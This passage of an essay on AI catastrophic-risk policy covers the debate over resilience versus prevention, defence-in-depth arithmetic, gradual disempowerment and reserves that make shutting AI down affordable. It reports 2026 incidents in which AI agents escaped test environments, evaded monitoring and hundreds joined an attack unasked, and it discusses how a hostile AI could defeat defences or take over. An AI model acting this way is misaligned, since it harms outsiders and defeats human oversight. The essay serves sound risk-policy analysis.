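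The speed of the loop depends heavily on how much research people still have to do. If AI did a quarter of a company's research instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the work would go only a third faster. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The figure suggests that the loop has had a modest effect so far, but a few more years of growth at that rate would make a large difference.

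The break-ins of 2026 bear on other parts of the argument. The model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face was only for internal research at OpenAI, so a company can have very capable systems at work before outsiders know about them. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined that attack, which shows that AI systems can cooperate in ways nobody asked them to. But these agents all belonged to one developer, and the systems of two rival countries might behave differently.

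The evidence on monitoring and restrictions is mixed. Agents escaped their test environments and sometimes evaded monitoring, but people could still stop them. The argument is about a system that people couldn't defeat, and nobody has yet had to deal with one.

### Choosing a policy when experts disagree

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a system is coming. They expect any AI to fail at minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, and they regard deception by AI models as an engineering problem. The failures of 2026 partly fit this view, since several happened during testing. But the tests harmed outsiders, which this view gives no reason to expect.

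They call a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further observations resolved the uncertainty. They contrast this with nuclear war, where more observation won't remove the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. The group also recalls early March 2020, when many people thought a Covid-19 pandemic was too uncertain to worry about. Uncertainty about a danger is a poor reason to act as if it were absent. Astronomers, for example, kept watching the asteroid while they were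 unsure whether it would hit.

Because of this uncertainty, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that resilience should be the overarching approach to catastrophic risk. They use Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens's list of four ways to govern a new technology: analysing its risks in advance, taking precautions, making people liable for harm, and building resilience. They argue that analysis and precaution suit AI badly because its risks are hard to identify before people use it. Liability works better, but courts may struggle to establish what caused a harm, and fear of lawsuits can hold back useful products. They favour resilience because a society can build it without knowing which harm will come.

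They mostly favour measures that would help whatever happens with AI, such as protecting the free press, hiring technical experts into government and setting up early warning systems. They admit that some other measures are a gamble. Releasing open models, making AI widely available to defenders and letting several regulators compete should help if AI is an ordinary technology, but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

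They also think measures designed for superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. Non-proliferation, for example, would leave a few companies in control of the best models. If thousands of products ran on one of those models, an attacker who found a flaw in it could exploit them all. Only the companies' own researchers would have the deep access that safety research needs. A developer that trusted its AI to judge which users are dangerous would have to give it more personal data and more freedom to act, and both would make the AI more powerful if it were hostile. Finally, they object to governments restricting people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people reject.

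The AI Futures Project doubts that spreading AI widely helps governments respond to a shock. It asks whether a government could more easily cut off a terrorist group's money in a world with a few large banks or one with thousands of cryptocurrencies. But it agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor on transparency rules, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and international cooperation, and describes the two as roughly 75% allies.

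The remaining quarter is hard to settle by compromise. Suppose that releasing a powerful open model does one unit of good if AI stays ordinary and 100 units of harm if it doesn't. The release is then worthwhile only if the chance that AI doesn't stay ordinary is below about 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations like this because nobody has a record of similar events or a precise model from which to work out the chance. They are right that nobody can calculate it, but a government that allows the release is still acting as if the chance were low, and one that forbids it is acting as if the chance were high. Being ready to change course also helps less with open models than with most policies, because a government can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

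### Three layers of defence

People who disagree about AI can still agree on what would have to go wrong for everyone to die. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg divide the path to extinction into three phases, with a layer of defence in each. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience, in their narrower sense, keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or preventing a long-term recovery.

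Suppose a terrorist group wants to release an engineered virus. Governments may prevent this by restricting access to the knowledge or materials the group needs. If the virus gets out, quarantines and vaccines may contain it. If those fail, some people may still survive because they live in isolated places or have several years of stored food, and they may be able to rebuild.

Extinction requires all three layers to fail, so its probability is a product:

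chance of extinction = chance that a disaster starts × chance that it then becomes global × chance that it then kills everyone.

If these chances are 10%, 20% and 5% over some period, the chance of extinction is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.1%. Halving any one of them halves the result:

| | Starts | Becomes global | Kills everyone | Chance of global catastrophe | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
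| No change | 10% | 20% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Better prevention | 5% | 20% | 5% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Better response | 10% | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Better resilience | 10% | 20% | 2.5% | 2% | 0.05% |

*Defense in depth*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that the benefit depends on the proportional change in each probability. Halving the last probability, a cut of two and a half percentage points, therefore does as much against extinction as halving the first, a cut of five, so the better one to fund is whichever is cheaper to halve. Because the easiest improvements to a layer usually come first, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find that it is usually best to invest significantly in all three layers.

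Better prevention or response halves the 2% chance of a global catastrophe, but better resilience in this narrow sense doesn't change it. Anyone who also cares about a disaster that kills a billion people but not everyone therefore has a reason to spend more on prevention and response than the extinction figures alone would justify.

Resilience, the last layer of defence, works better against some dangers than others. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which regions could best withstand a global catastrophe, covers nuclear war, pandemics, large cyberattacks, volcanic eruptions and other dangers, and finds that no place is resilient to all of them. Australia does well against the widest range, but it would still need trade and cooperation with other countries. Isolation and the ability to grow enough food help in many cases. *Extinction of the human species* concludes that it is unclear whether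 nuclear war, pandemics or environmental damage could plausibly kill everyone. Against dangers like these, a few well-supplied islands could prevent human extinction, though the catastrophe would still be terrible.

### A cause that defeats every layer

The multiplication is always correct if each chance is worked out for disasters that have already passed the earlier layers. But people can't always halve one chance and leave the others alone. Imagine 10,000 equally likely futures that match the original figures, so that a disaster starts in 1,000 of them, becomes global in 200 and kills everyone in 10. Suppose that all ten extinctions come from one cause, an AI system capable enough to defeat every defence:

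| Cause | Starts | Becomes global | Kills everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other disasters | 990 | 190 | 0 |
| Capable adversary | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 10 |

If better safety rules now halve the number of other disasters, a disaster starts in only 505 futures, and the first chance falls from 10% to about 5%. The chance of extinction stays the same, because all ten extinctions still happen. The remaining disasters are more dangerous on average, so the later chances rise enough to cancel the fall in the first. Food stores would not prevent any of the extinctions in this example either, but they would save many lives in the 190 futures with other global catastrophes.

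A capable adversary could get through several layers of defence because it can adapt. Unlike a virus, a hostile AI system could search for survivors, hide its preparations from investigators, or disrupt the communications that governments need for a joint response. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues themselves say the largest chance of extinction comes from risks against which all three defences are weak.

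The AI Futures Project makes a similar point with a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens. A good password protects people from ordinary criminals, but it won't save them if Israel's intelligence service wants to kill them. Spy agencies therefore pay close attention to their staff's loyalty as well as to passwords. The equivalent of loyalty for AI is alignment, which is a form of prevention.

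How much this weakens the case for resilience depends on how capable the adversary is. If it got past response and resilience only half the time each, it would cause extinction in two or three of its ten futures instead of all ten, and strengthening either layer would help again. The AI Futures Project expects an adversary closer to the one in the table, while Narayanan and Kapoor doubt there will be an adversary at all.

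### Sudden collapse and slow decline

An irreversible catastrophe can also develop slowly. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. Decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by superintelligent AI, that kills everyone or permanently cripples humanity. Accumulative risk comes from smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a further event causes an irreversible collapse.

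Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Criminals attack power grids through networks of hijacked household devices, and fake recordings are so common that people can barely hold a rational public debate. Each problem makes the others harder to deal with. For example, a government that nobody believes will struggle to organise a response to a blackout.

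A simple model shows why resilience matters here. Suppose society has a capacity of 100 and collapses permanently if that falls below 50. A large shock takes away 30, so a society at full capacity survives one. But suppose each small disruption takes away 10, and people restore only 8 before the next one. After eleven disruptions, capacity is down to 78, and a large shock would cause permanent collapse. In Holling's terms, the incomplete repairs have made the bowl shallower. If people restore 9 each time, it takes 21 disruptions for society to become this vulnerable, and if they restore all 10, it never does.

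Narayanan and Kapoor say their priorities roughly match what Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risk. They consider such risks unlikely to be existential but extremely serious, and they worry more about companies and governments using AI for their own ends than about attackers.

A decline might not need a final shock. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because companies have to attract workers and customers, and governments need people's taxes. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. If AI does nearly all the work, companies and governments will have much less reason to care what people want. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for instance, has little incentive to give its citizens a say.

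People might not notice until it was too late, because the economy could grow quickly throughout. In the milder version that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay well off but lose their influence over what the economy produces. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy, and they can no longer afford basic necessities. Krueger and Ammann are both co-authors, so a leading advocate of resilience and one of its sharpest critics share this worry.

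Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues take enough account of people fighting back. Both accounts describe many ways one problem can worsen another, but none in which a problem provokes a reaction that holds it back. Jedlička thinks societies would notice what was happening and organise against it, and that the expectation of powerful AI could itself cause major conflict. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

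He is probably right that resistance would change the course of events, but its timing matters a great deal. Nurses can win a strike because their hospital can't run without them. If AI could do their work, the hospital could wait until they gave up. Kulveit and colleagues also expect that organisations that resist the pressure to replace people will lose out to those that don't. People therefore have the most influence while others still depend on their work, but that is also when the danger is hardest to see.

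Slow decline at least leaves people time to adapt. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the effort against a gradual loss of control would have to go into managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's economic needs. But payments that a government can cancel at will are weak protection if the government no longer needs its citizens. Legal rights or shares in AI companies might last longer, if people obtain them early. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

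Ordinary resilience measures could help most against Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, because they repair the damage that makes a final shock fatal. They could help least against the sudden takeover that the AI Futures Project fears, though resilience might still help to stop a dangerous AI system before it completes a takeover.

### Reserves that make it affordable to switch AI off

A government that suspects AI agents are slipping out of human control could switch off the data centres where they run, or even networks and power supplies, but hospitals, payments and food deliveries may depend on the same systems. The Texas power cuts of 2021 were deadly, and a leader who expects worse across a whole country may wait for certainty and lose the chance to act.

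Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that reserves could make leaders more willing to order a necessary shutdown, because they would know that people would still have food, medicine and essential power. He considers food the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, although he says no government has acted on their findings. He also wants countries to protect medicine supplies and build backup power. Countries can make these preparations without solving alignment or agreeing to slow AI down.

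The effect could be large. Suppose that losing control would kill 10 million people, and that a shutdown would certainly prevent this but would kill 200,000 people in a country without reserves. A government that wants to minimise expected deaths should order the shutdown once the chance of disaster exceeds 2%. If reserves cut the deaths from a shutdown to 20,000, it should do so once the chance exceeds 0.2%. If the chance doubles every day, the government with reserves can act more than three days sooner.

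Acting sooner also means more false alarms. Of 500 shutdowns ordered at a 0.2% chance of disaster, 499 would be unnecessary, and each would kill 20,000 people. No government would stay in power after many of those, even if the calculation justified every one. Reserves are therefore most useful when combined with better ways of checking an alarm and with smaller shutdowns that leave hospitals running.

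Gruetzemacher says reserves could also deter a hostile AI system, because it would have to expect that people were willing to shut it down. This is much more speculative, because it assumes that the system weighs its chances and believes the threat. Such a system might also act before the reserves were ready. He also acknowledges that AI systems can spread across borders, and a country with reserves can switch off only its own data centres.

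Economists who estimate how much to spend on reducing extinction risk generally treat that spending as prevention. Food and medicine reserves would partly count as prevention, because they could help people stop a catastrophe before it became irreversible. They would also be useful in a storm or a pandemic, so even a government that doubts the danger from AI has reason to pay for them.

### How dependence takes the option away

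The more work people hand over to AI, the more harm a shutdown does. If the 20,000 deaths from a shutdown doubled every two years, they would reach 320,000 after eight years. A government would then need to see a 3.2% chance of disaster before shutting AI down, which is a higher threshold than the country without reserves had at the start.

Gruetzemacher lists extreme dependence on AI as one way people could lose control without any AI system being hostile. They might forget how to do essential work, lose control of infrastructure, or be unable to agree to switch AI off. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could begin before AI takes over the work. A hospital that expects AI to sort emergency patients within five years has less reason to train nurses to do it now, so the skill can start to disappear.

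Reserves have to include people who can distribute food, run a pharmacy and restart a power station without AI, because full warehouses are little help if only an AI system can work out where to send the lorries.

Some resilience measures could deepen dependence on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor want defenders to adopt AI widely, and a hospital that uses it to find flaws in its software every week will be safer from criminals. But shutting down the AI would also remove that protection, perhaps just when the hospital needed it. The hospital can keep using AI and limit this risk by separating its networks and keeping offline backups, which work whether or not the AI is running.

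Yearly drills could also measure this dependence. If a city ran its hospitals, water supply and food deliveries without AI for one weekend a year, officials would learn roughly how much harm a longer shutdown would do and, after a few years, whether it was increasing.
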